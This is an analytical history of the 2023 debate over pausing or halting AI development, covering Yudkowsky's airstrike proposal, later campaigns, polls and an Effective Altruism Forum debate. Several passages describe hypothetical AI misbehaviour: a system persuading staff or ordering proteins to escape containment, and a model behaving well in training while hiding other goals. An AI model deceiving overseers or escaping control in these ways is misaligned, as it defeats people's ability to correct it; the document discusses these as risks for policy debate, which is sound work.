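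Some readers took this as a proposal to drop nuclear bombs on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky replied in an addendum on 31 March that he meant a conventional strike on a data centre, which the allies should carry out even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. In his view, the other country would then be responsible for any nuclear exchange. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

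This is the natural reading of "run some risk". However, when Yudkowsky quoted the sentence in his defence, he left out its first part, which is harder to defend. It is reasonable to think extinction is worse than a nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. But people were understandably alarmed when he asked diplomats to announce that ranking to other nuclear powers.

Yudkowsky wanted the threat stated openly so that no country would mistake it for a bluff. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believe that a large GPU cluster might kill everyone, and Russia starts building one. The three would destroy it even if they were sure Russia would retaliate. If Russia thinks they are bluffing, it will go ahead, and all four will end up in a war that a clear warning might have prevented. Yudkowsky thought this kind of vagueness about what countries would do had started both world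 wars. He added that the allies should be explicit even if they were wrong about the danger, because what matters is how they will act.

This is ordinary deterrence, which works only if the threat is believable. Russia would have to believe that three governments would risk their own cities over a data center, and it would be unlikely to believe that unless those governments visibly shared Yudkowsky's fears.

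Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten a country that hadn't signed. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. Without it, he wrote, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post of excerpts from the article, added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria and noted that neither attack had led to war. Another member, Jason, pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The two strikes are therefore weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed opponent such as Russia or China would respond, which is the case Yudkowsky's sentence was about.

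Yudkowsky proposed threatening non-signatories because he thought no halt could work if every country had to join voluntarily. A coalition of nuclear powers could in theory decide to impose one, he wrote, but he did not expect them to. "I expect that we all die," he wrote in the same addendum, which he had posted on Twitter.

He made the same proposal in a short TED talk that spring. On 7 May, bayesed (2023) shared the talk on LessWrong in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, after a TEDx channel had posted it early. In the transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he asks governments to track GPU sales, monitor all data centres and risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored one, and again says he doesn't expect them to do so.

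### The quarrel over "violence"

Many of the loudest critics described the article as a call for violence. Mowshowitz, who wrote a long analysis of the article and its reception, singled out Mike Solana for saying both that AI safety advocates would get someone killed and that they couldn't believe their own warnings, since anyone who did would already be killing people.

Yudkowsky had answered on 30 March, in the first of his two addenda. He wrote that politics rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. A treaty can mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said he had been frank about this because George Orwell had taught him that vague language wins support for brutal policies without anyone having to justify the harm they do. He welcomed arguments that a halt was not worth the force it would require. But he distinguished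 lawful force from unlawful force, and wrote that people who say they oppose violence usually mean the unlawful kind. He thinks laws against new housing are wrong, for example, but he does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them.

He had drawn this distinction in February, when he denied that alignment theorists advocate violence and then explained that by violence he meant individuals initiating force. He already supported an international ban, enforced by police or even soldiers, on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

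Mowshowitz agreed with him. In common usage, he wrote, a call for violence means urging people to commit unlawful acts, or urging a government to launch a particular attack now. Police are willing to shoot bank robbers to deter people from robbing banks, and governments would likewise be willing to bomb a data centre to deter anyone from building it.

The distinction between lawful and unlawful force is a good answer to those who compare Yudkowsky to a terrorist, but a weaker defence of the airstrikes. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a country that never signed the treaty breaks no agreement by building a data centre, so a strike on it would not be treaty enforcement. Another replied that a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and openly built such weapons could still expect retaliation, perhaps military. The second commenter also thought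 that if the major powers had signed the AI treaty, smaller countries might shut down their rogue data centres, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come long before bombs.

After the TED talk, the host asked Yudkowsky whether he would consider anything justifiable to stop AI. He answered that a halt requires governments and international agreements, and that he had never proposed violence by individuals. He said the "killer argument" against such violence was that it would not work. This is a weak reason, because it would no longer apply as soon as somebody thought of an attack that might work.

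Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave better reasons in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, a LessWrong post from early April 2023. He wrote that people on LessWrong can compare two outcomes without recommending anything, but in a policy debate, someone who says an outcome is worse than war will seem to endorse war. People can believe that an outcome is worse than war and still refuse to start a war to prevent it. They may have a rule against starting wars, or worry that endorsing one will make other wars more likely. They may have been given the power to start a war only because people trusted them not to. And if many people dispute the belief behind the war, acting on it unilaterally is a kind of defection, since everyone would be worse off if everyone did the same.

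Ngo's post didn't mention Yudkowsky, but readers applied it to his sentence about nuclear risk. One reader thought the sentence made sense to anyone who understood deterrence, and that others had misread it as something simpler and crazier. Another thought five minutes of reflection would have shown that this was the sentence people would misread.

Ngo's distinction explains that misreading well, but it doesn't explain the anger about airstrikes, because there Yudkowsky did recommend an action. Ngo also wrote, however, that advocating widely supported international interventions that rest on force breaks no taboo, whereas the taboo on violence by individuals is strong and very important to keep. A halt would need wide support to qualify as such an intervention, and it did not have that support in April 2023.

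### Objections from people who feared AI

Some advocates worried that Yudkowsky would damage their credibility. One forum commenter expected the article to fail and thought it would then be harder to work with people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another feared that if several years passed without a disaster, nobody would listen to the next warning. A reader commenting on *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* had entered the field because of him and considered him one of the smartest people alive, but thought that having him as the field's public face would be "devastating".

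There was a little evidence the other way. A forum member sent the article to four friends who had nothing to do with effective altruism or AI. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts took the possibility seriously, it made sense to slow development drastically. A second wanted safeguards too, but found the article overwrought and noticed that steps were missing from the argument. The forum member concluded that the friends were open to the article's ideas. Four friends of one person are very weak evidence about newcomers in general, but at least some could dislike the article's tone and still accept its point.

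Mowshowitz would have made the same central demand, an international agreement to ban sufficiently large training runs, but without the two widely quoted sentences. He admitted he couldn't tell how much Yudkowsky's bluntness had contributed to the attention he received, which included a question at a White House briefing. Mowshowitz was more critical of what followed, when Yudkowsky felt obliged to answer every hypothetical question people put to him online. He thought at least two of the answers were both wrong and unwise.

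Other critics objected to Yudkowsky's certainty. He had written that many researchers shared his expectation, but the median estimate in the surveys Grace cited was 5–10%. A forum commenter argued that people who know their views are far from those of other experts should be cautious about extreme actions, even if they have already tried to allow for the disagreement. The commenter was much less worried about recommending such actions to governments, which would also hear from experts with views closer to the middle.

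A developer who posted as TeddyW denied that people in his field believed they were about to kill everyone, and said they worked on AI because they thought it would benefit humanity. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, replied that he knew of many in machine learning who thought AGI was likely to kill everyone and worked on it anyway. Linch, another forum member, had never met anyone building AGI who put the chance above 50%, but often talked to people at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind who put it between 0.1% and 10%. Linch did not think the moral difference between 5% and 50% was very large.

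Mowshowitz thought the halt was the only known sane proposal for someone who believed what Yudkowsky did. He himself saw a substantial chance of extinction but also other ways to survive, so he supported global limits on training runs but was willing to sacrifice less for them than Yudkowsky was. People who doubted that AGI was coming soon had no reason to support the proposal as Yudkowsky had stated it.

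He was also more hopeful about enforcement. He argued that an agreement would be in China's interest and that governments could probably uphold it without bombing anything. A reader who identified with the Chinese side disagreed, writing that Chinese researchers did not believe AI would kill everyone and that, after the American restrictions on chip exports, Beijing would see a treaty as an attempt to keep China behind. Someone replied that nobody in the United States had cared three years earlier either. A Russian reader, who disliked the talk of bombing Russia, asked whether supporters would also accept a strike on an American data centre if Russia and China signed and the United States refused. Several said yes, as a rule without exceptions requires.

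The sharpest exchange was about the fear of war. A forum member called justsaying, who was frightened of AGI, accepted that the plan made sense for someone with a p(doom) above 99%. But justsaying put the risk below 20%, believed most experts did too, and called the plan "absolutely insane" at that level. Justsaying argued that China would be pursuing a central goal of its government, and that most people could not see the danger that supposedly justified bombing it. Bensinger answered that even a 15% risk of extinction from AGI should make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war.

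### An illustration: extinction risk against war risk

justsaying then asked Bensinger how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, and how much of the risk from AI the policy would remove. An example with invented numbers can show why those questions matter.

Suppose a nuclear war would kill half the world's 8 billion people, and a worldwide halt removes half the risk of extinction from AI. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance that a nuclear-armed country defies the halt, and that bombing its data centre leads to nuclear war 40% of the time. The halt then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, since 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

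Let p be p(doom) without a halt, r the share of that risk which the halt removes, and w the added chance of war. Without a halt, the expected share of humanity that dies is p. With a halt it is

w/2 + (1 − w/2) × p(1 − r),

which is the expected share that dies in the war, plus the share of everyone else that AI still kills. The table gives expected deaths in billions for four combinations of r and w. The last column gives the p(doom) above which the halt saves lives.

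| Policy | p(doom) 99% | p(doom) 20% | Saves lives above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 7.9 | 1.6 | |
| Halt removes half the risk, adds 10 points of war risk | 4.2 | 1.2 | 10% |
| Halt removes a tenth, adds 10 points | 7.2 | 1.8 | 34% |
| Halt removes half, adds 50 points | 5.0 | 2.6 | 40% |
| Halt removes a tenth, adds 50 points | 7.3 | 3.1 | 77% |

At a p(doom) of 99%, the halt saves lives in every case, because AI would otherwise have killed almost everyone who dies in the war. At 20%, it saves lives only if it removes a large share of the risk and adds little danger of war. Bensinger and justsaying could therefore agree on p(doom) and still disagree about the policy.

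How much risk a halt removes depends on what happens while it lasts. If countries train models in secret, or if nobody has solved alignment by the time the halt breaks down, the halt will have postponed the danger without reducing it much. Any risk of war from enforcement also grows with the halt's length. If enforcement adds a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, the total over 30 years is about 26%.

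The example counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, while a nuclear war with survivors would not. In the least favourable case at 20%, the halt lowers the chance of extinction by only two percentage points, but it would still be worthwhile to anyone who considers extinction more than about ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

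A halt would do harm even if it didn't lead to war. One LessWrong commenter estimated that at least 1.9 billion people would die of ageing during a 30-year ban, assuming that only advanced AI could have saved them. If that assumption were right, those deaths alone would outweigh everything the halt would save at a p(doom) of 20%. Few people would accept the assumption without much better evidence, but even a small chance that it is right means many expected deaths.

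In the same forum discussion, David Mathers had warned against doing "crazy-sounding stuff" because such a quick calculation favours it. The calculation also leaves out every policy between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power. Mowshowitz wanted an agreement that major countries would keep mostly out of self-interest. If it removed nearly as much risk as Yudkowsky's version with a much smaller chance of war, it would be better at 20%, and very likely also at 99%. Yudkowsky went further because he thought one country outside the agreement could still kill everyone.

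## New signatories, new campaigns and public opinion, April to August 2023

Between April and August 2023, several people proposed stops longer than the letter's six months but less absolute than Yudkowsky's halt. During the same period, the heads of the leading laboratories publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction, while continuing to develop it.

### Two essays in April

In mid-April the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic. At a dinner in London that February, a leading researcher had told him that AGI was possible "from now onwards". Afterwards he thought about his four-year-old and became angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. He signed the Future of Life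 Institute's letter, which he called "a valuable first step".

Hogarth's own proposal went much further. He noted that governments regulate new drugs through clinical trials but place far stricter controls on research that makes viruses more dangerous, and have at times halted it. He wanted to treat narrow AI systems like new drugs and "God-like AI", his name for superintelligence, like the virus research. Experts would work on God-like AI only in a highly secure facility called the Island, which would have no connection to outside networks. Any other attempt to build it would be illegal, and nobody could sell such a system until it was provably safe. He modelled the organisation on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments run without a profit motive.

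Hogarth's proposal is nearly as strict as Yudkowsky's halt outside the Island, and it also has no end date. But it lets research continue inside, whereas Yudkowsky allowed no exceptions for governments. The two men disagree about whether people can contain something smarter than themselves. In Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* scenario, the system orders proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them. Hogarth's facility would block the email, but the system could still try to persuade the staff who talk to it.

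Hogarth thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the newest chips. Laboratories were waiting for hardware that might let them use 100 times as much compute in 2024 as the largest existing models had needed. He also wanted legislators to question AI leaders under oath about their timelines and their confidence in alignment. He believed the leaders would sincerely welcome government intervention, but he expected the race to continue until a catastrophe alerted people to the danger. He said he would stop investing in companies that contributed to the race. In June the British government made him chair of its new taskforce on advanced AI.

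Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the letter in TIME on 25 April. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) compared superintelligence to an approaching asteroid that people mock or ignore. Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, the top of the range Grace had reported from surveys. The institute's newsletter had not mentioned extinction when it argued for the pause in March, but Tegmark now argued for it mainly on those grounds.

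Tegmark relied on an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Each round would need fewer people, and the time between rounds might shrink from years to weeks or hours. Tegmark thought the argument held even if the language models of the time seemed unlikely to improve themselves this way, because AGI could be set to work finding a better design. Researchers had no trustworthy plan for controlling the result, so he concluded that they needed more time.

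He told people who worried about China that six months would not change who won the race, and that it was "a suicide race" only the machine would win. The first argument works only for a short pause. Anyone who wants to stop for decades has to rely on the second, which persuades only people who already think superintelligence is uncontrollable.

Tegmark linked to Yudkowsky's article as one of the rare exceptions to the mainstream press's silence about superintelligence, but he did not ask for a worldwide halt himself. He said the pause was meant to give people time to put safety standards and plans in place.

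### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google, where he had worked for a decade. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without affecting his employer, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). He partly regretted his life's work, and consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Fortune (2023) noted that he had not signed the March letter.

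Hinton told the New York Times that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers*. Taken literally, this is a conditional pause with no time limit, which is more demanding than the pause the letter proposed.

Geoffrey Hinton did not campaign for a pause. He told Reuters on 5 May that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change. He thought climate change at least had an obvious remedy, which was to stop burning carbon, while for AI it was "not at all clear what you should do". He considered the risk existential and close, but he called a pause in research "utterly unrealistic", according to HotHardware's *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity*.

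These remarks are consistent if the first is about what companies ought to do and the second about what they will do. Yudkowsky had been in much the same position in 2022 but, unlike Hinton, he called for a halt anyway the following spring. Hinton's departure is good evidence that an eminent researcher took extinction seriously, but it is a mistake to count him as a supporter of the six-month pause.

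### Altman at the Senate, 16 May

Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes him as saying, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He proposed a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety rules. He also wanted independent audits.

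He did not want a pause. He told the senators that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it and was not yet training a successor. He thought audits and safety tests mattered more than a pause, and he asked what companies were supposed to do when the six months ended, and whether they would pause for another six.

The question was fair, because the letter did not answer it. Altman's proposed licence was also a kind of conditional stop, since a company that failed the tests could not go ahead. The Future of Life Institute had asked for something similar in April, when it proposed risk assessments before large training runs. But the letter wanted companies to wait while governments wrote the rules, whereas Altman's proposal let them carry on. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, testified beside Altman and also asked for a new agency, with safety reviews before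 companies release their systems widely.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software company, founded PauseAI that spring. The letter had been a request to companies from well-known people, whereas anyone could join PauseAI and protest publicly for a pause. In May a few members held the group's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Holly Elmore defended this kind of public campaigning to effective altruists in September.

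The group took its name and threshold from the letter, but not the letter's time limit. PauseAI (2024) calls for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. This version of the proposal is from October 2024, so some details may date from after the group's first summer.

The proposal would put the pause into a treaty that every member of the United Nations signs. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would approve large training runs before they began and new systems before companies released them. It would look for secret training runs by tracking GPUs, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and encouraging whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images, would stay legal.

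A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or if its developers expected it to be more capable. Unlike the letter, this definition includes criteria that an inspector could measure. The research group Epoch later estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If that is right, the ban would also cover some models trained with fewer operations than GPT-4.

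PauseAI sets two conditions for ending the pause, and both are hard to meet. Developers would have to guarantee that a system was safe, and the system would have to be under strong democratic control, because the group considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country. If alignment proves unsolvable, the group believes nobody should ever train such systems. If alignment takes 30 years or more, as Yudkowsky expected, the pause would last about as long as the halt he proposed. It would still be a conditional pause, and companies could train smaller models in the meantime.

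PauseAI disagrees most clearly with Yudkowsky about countries that refuse to take part. It relies on a treaty that everyone signs, which Yudkowsky thought unworkable, and its proposal contains no threat of airstrikes. The group wants individual countries, above all the United States, to start pausing immediately, but acknowledges that it doesn't expect any of them to give up a competitive advantage for long while others continue.

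The group does share his worry about falling costs. Once better chips and algorithms let people train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, inspecting data centres won't help. The group therefore suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, or even limiting improvements in hardware. These measures would reach well beyond the handful of companies that the March letter would have affected.

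### The extinction statement, 30 May

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) on 30 May. The signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the AI extinction statement, though none of them had signed the March letter. Hinton and Bengio signed too. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories a historic coalition in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) and noted that no leaders from Meta had joined. LeCun and Marcus were also missing, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*.

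They could all agree because the sentence contains no policy. "Mitigating" a risk could mean licensing companies, paying for more alignment research or shutting down every large GPU cluster. The sentence also doesn't estimate how likely extinction is, so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 99% could both sign. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, its announcement on LessWrong, CAIS hoped to bring the risk further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, argued in the press release that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19, and that governments should set up institutions for AI before they needed them.

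Most of the leading advocates of a pause or a halt signed within a day. An archived copy of the list from 31 May includes the following people, apart from Marcus.

| Person | Signed the March letter | Signed the extinction statement | Position on a stop in spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Indefinite worldwide halt |
| Nate Soares | Yes | Yes | Much more than six months |
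| Max Tegmark | Yes | Yes | Six-month pause to write safety standards |
| Ian Hogarth | Yes | Yes | Ban outside one secure international facility |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes | No further scaling until developers understand control, but a pause is unrealistic |
| Sam Altman | No | Yes | Licences and audits, no pause |
| Gary Marcus | Yes | No | Pause, then safety reviews by an agency |

Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter because he thought its remedy was too small. The statement was in one way weaker than his own position, since it put extinction by AI alongside nuclear war, while he had wanted diplomats to rank preventing it above preventing a nuclear exchange. But the statement described the danger without proposing a response, so he could sign it without endorsing a remedy he thought inadequate. For the same reason, a signature on the statement does not show that the person wanted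 a pause, still less a halt.

Some signatories may not have agreed even with the single sentence. The security expert Bruce Schneier later said that he had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not the word "extinction".

Critics asked why people who feared their own products kept making them. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami, and that developers who feared it could put on the brakes. Emily Bender, a researcher who had criticised the March letter, accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, bias and wasted energy. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) suggested that the warning might be a marketing ploy.

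Marketing is a poor explanation for the warnings of Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google, or Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut the industry down. It is more reasonable to suspect company heads of it. Tegmark had already offered the usual defence, that no company can pause alone. This explains why Altman did not stop on his own, but not why he opposed a pause that would also have covered his rivals.

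The statement changed how people could talk about the danger. One signatory later wrote on LessWrong that almost every talk they gave to officials and business leaders included a slide with the statement and some of its signatories. Before 2023, the charge of being cranks had kept many people quiet, but advocates could now answer it by naming the chief executives who agreed with them. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety contrasted its statement, which was meant to establish a consensus about risk, with the March letter, which had called for a specific policy.

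### Leahy, Bengio and Russell by the summer

Connor Leahy told ABC News that the statement showed it was already "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real", and that the people building AI took them seriously. He did not say there how long a stop should last. He had signed the March letter despite disagreeing with parts of it.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the letter and the statement, testified to the same Senate subcommittee as Altman on 25 July. Bengio thought AI as capable as people might arrive within two decades, perhaps within a few years. He told the senators that governments could reduce the danger by limiting who has access to powerful systems, how misaligned the systems' goals are, how much raw intellectual power they have and how much they can do in the world. Limits on intellectual power could include a cap on training, but he was asking mainly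 for regulation and research rather than a fixed-length pause on all work.

Russell wanted licences for companies, a register of systems and a mandatory off switch. If a system crossed certain lines, for example by copying itself or breaking into other computers, its maker would have to take it off the market. He feared extinction for reasons similar to Yudkowsky's. In a 2021 lecture that Hogarth quotes, he imagined the United Nations asking an AI to make the oceans less acidic without poisoning anything or harming fish. The AI invents a catalyst that meets every requirement but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone dies "slowly and painfully".

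By July, two of the experts the Future of Life Institute had consulted about its letter were asking Congress for permanent rules. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since the letter had presented the pause as time to start writing such rules, and Congress could write them.

### What the polls asked

Pollsters began asking Americans about all this within days of the letter. The questions below are paraphrases.

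| Poll, 2023 | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Would you support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? (The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one.) | 20,810 US adults | 69% support |
| YouGov, April | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | About 1,000 US adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
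| Rethink Priorities, April | Would you support a pause on some AI development? (The introduction was more neutral.) | 2,444 US adults | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Ipsos for Reuters, May | Does AI threaten the future of humanity? | 4,415 US adults | 61% yes, 22% no |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Should AI development slow down or speed up? | 1,001 US voters | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |

The AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that favoured regulation, commissioned its poll from YouGov. CAIS cited the May result in its press release as a sign of growing public concern, without giving the question or the sample.

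Supporters of a pause clearly outnumbered opponents, but the size of the majority depended on the question. The two April polls about a pause differ by 18 percentage points. With samples this large, chance would explain two or three points. The rest probably comes from differences in wording and in how the pollsters found and weighted their respondents. YouGov mentioned a large group of experts on one side in its question, and many people who had never thought about the subject may have deferred to them.

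The 46% figure measures how worried people were, not how likely they thought extinction was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it. When Rethink Priorities asked which of several dangers was most likely to wipe out humanity, only 4% chose AI, against 42% for nuclear war. People's concern about AI does not show that they would risk a nuclear war to prevent extinction from AI, as Yudkowsky wanted governments to do.

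None of these questions described a halt with no end date or mentioned the possible drawbacks of stopping. "Slow down" could mean anything from a few extra safety tests to a ban. PauseAI cites support of 64% to 69% among Americans for its own pause, but the higher figure matches YouGov's, which was for a six-month pause. A respondent who would accept a six-month pause might well reject one that could last decades.

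Support for an indefinite halt among voters in July was probably not much above 72%, the share who said AI should slow down, because almost anyone who wanted a halt would presumably have said that too. Support could have been far lower. To measure it, a pollster would have had to describe the halt, how long it would last and how it would be enforced.

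## The Effective Altruism Forum debate on a pause, September 2023

In *AI Pause Debate Week*, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Effective Altruism Forum, invited writers to argue whether advocates should push for a pause. He doubted that the March letter would stop anyone from training AI, but he thought it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce extinction risk. The writers' main posts appeared between 16 and 25 September. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists them alongside later additions.

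Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but nobody argued for the six-month pause. Scott Alexander suggested why in *Pause For Thought*, his October 2023 summary of the debate. He thought people had signed the letter to support various positions, and that hardly any of them wanted exactly what it asked for. Most people also expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so a pause of that length would change nothing.

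### What a pause would contain

David Manheim, who studies large-scale risks, complained that nobody can usefully agree or disagree with a moratorium without details. He knew of no proposal for a pause that he could support, because none had clear criteria, enough backing from governments and companies, or a workable means of monitoring. He also suspected that companies would only pretend to observe a voluntary six-month pause, carrying on as before and releasing their products a little later.

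Manheim wanted governments to first set up the laws and institutions needed for a stop. Every country would immediately pass a law that, from 2025, banned training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 without review by an international regulator that could refuse permission. In the meantime, developers of anything larger than GPT-3 would have to register it, describe its training data and predict its capabilities. The ban on each dangerous kind of system would have no end date, but the regulator could relax it once experts agreed that such systems were safe. This conditional pause is much closer to a permanent licensing system than to what the letter proposed.

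One reader pointed out that a limit on giant language models would not prevent some of the harms Manheim cited as reasons for urgency, such as those from a specialised program that could design chemical weapons. Manheim replied that governments would need to track computing power in either case. That is true for large specialised models, but tracking computing power would miss a small one.

Thomas Larsen suggested more modest measures for the United States. He wanted the government to be able to monitor AI development, for example by protecting whistleblowers, and to slow or stop it in an emergency, for example through licences and the power to shut down a dangerous project. He did not claim these measures would guarantee safety.

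None of these posts explained in much detail how governments would enforce a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a system for cutting off access to the computers that dangerous training runs need. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI co-wrote the paper.

In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed with most of Manheim's post, including its call for an agreement among many countries to pause large training runs. But he wanted a long pause, because people had little idea how to make a smarter-than-human system reliable. He expected that once someone built one, people would have very little time to work this out before the technology spread and killed everyone.

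Manheim's regulator could approve safe systems only if somebody could tell which systems were safe. If Bensinger was right, nobody could tell, and the regulator would have to refuse every application for years.

An anonymous employee of a major AI laboratory, who wrote the last of the main posts, replied that much of Bensinger's case depended on superhuman AI being almost certain to kill everyone, whoever builds it. A pause might help the least careful developers catch up, which would hardly matter in that case but would matter a great deal if a careful developer had a fair chance of success. The employee and most of the other critics of a pause believed that careful developers did have a chance.

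### Belrose: a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She reasoned that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time and have to correct it as they see it misbehave. A pause would limit alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align pretty well. She was not troubled that users could trick GPT-4 into saying harmful things, since people can trick a well-meaning human too.

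As evidence, she cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. She considered most of their theories from that period useless or misleading. Her examples included MIRI's research, which MIRI itself said had failed, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had described something like the direction alignment research later took.

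The years before 2020 are a poor guide to a pause in 2023, because researchers would still have had GPT-4 to study. The effect of a pause on their work would depend on how much they could still learn from it. Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. This is weak evidence, as he admitted, but it suggests that a pause of a year or two would not have left them idle. Belrose's objection would be much stronger against a pause of ten or twenty years.

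Belrose was also more hopeful about alignment than most of the others. Most children grow up fairly decent even though nobody can read or rewrite the connections in their brains, whereas developers can read and change every number in an AI model. They train it by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each number would affect the model's performance and then adjusts the numbers to improve it. Belrose thought that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would almost surely weaken the plan, because the planning would not help the model earn good ratings.

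Commenters answered that planning and gathering knowledge do earn good ratings, and that a system very good at both might conclude that it would be better off without people. A model that behaves well only during training would get the same ratings as one that always behaves well. Steven Byrnes and Rafael Harth were among those who worried that training could produce a model that is pleasant to the people who control it but has other goals, so GPT-4's good behavior did little to reassure them. Alexander found that this dispute ended unresolved.

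Her last, political argument was that the pause governments actually adopted would differ from the one advocates would design. She expected some important countries to stay out, and the researchers who cared least about safety to go to work for laboratories there, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily in AI while they had the chance. She also quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes as a sign of how relations between countries inside and outside the pause might go.

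Gerald Monroe, a commenter, agreed that a worldwide pause was hopeless, since many countries had built nuclear weapons despite the danger. Manheim drew the opposite conclusion, because treaties had limited some weapons and fewer countries had the bomb than would otherwise have built it. He also cited the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Belrose has the stronger argument as long as governments see AGI mainly as a prize, since no country gave up much wealth or power by forgoing human cloning. If governments came to fear AGI as much as Bensinger did, they would be less tempted to cheat, as in Katja Grace's game.

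The argument about realistic pauses continued long after the debate. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* is a reply to a later critic, Leicht, who also expected any pause to be unilateral and worse than nothing. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog, the pause supporter denies that anyone is asking for a unilateral pause. As evidence, Alexander quotes David Krueger, a speaker at a round of pause protests, who wanted company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, and then everyone else. Under this plan America would not stop alone, but the plan doesn't address Belrose's prediction that politicians would give advocates something worse than they asked for.

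### When to begin

The anonymous laboratory researcher wanted companies to pause when a model failed a safety test and to resume only after showing that the danger would not occur. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had a set of tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A company might have to stop once its model could do 80% of the necessary tasks 80% of the time. Some companies were already starting to write such conditions into their safety policies.

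The researcher gave reasons to wait before pausing. Alignment researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause began. The pause might also last longer, because people would have seen clearer evidence of danger. Companies wouldn't have to stop anything they were already doing, and almost everyone could accept the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system.

Yet the same researcher, though employed by a major laboratory, would have preferred a worldwide, permanent ban, perhaps alongside one tightly monitored government project to build safe AI. This is roughly Ian Hogarth's "Island" proposal. The researcher set it aside only because hardly anyone thought it realistic.

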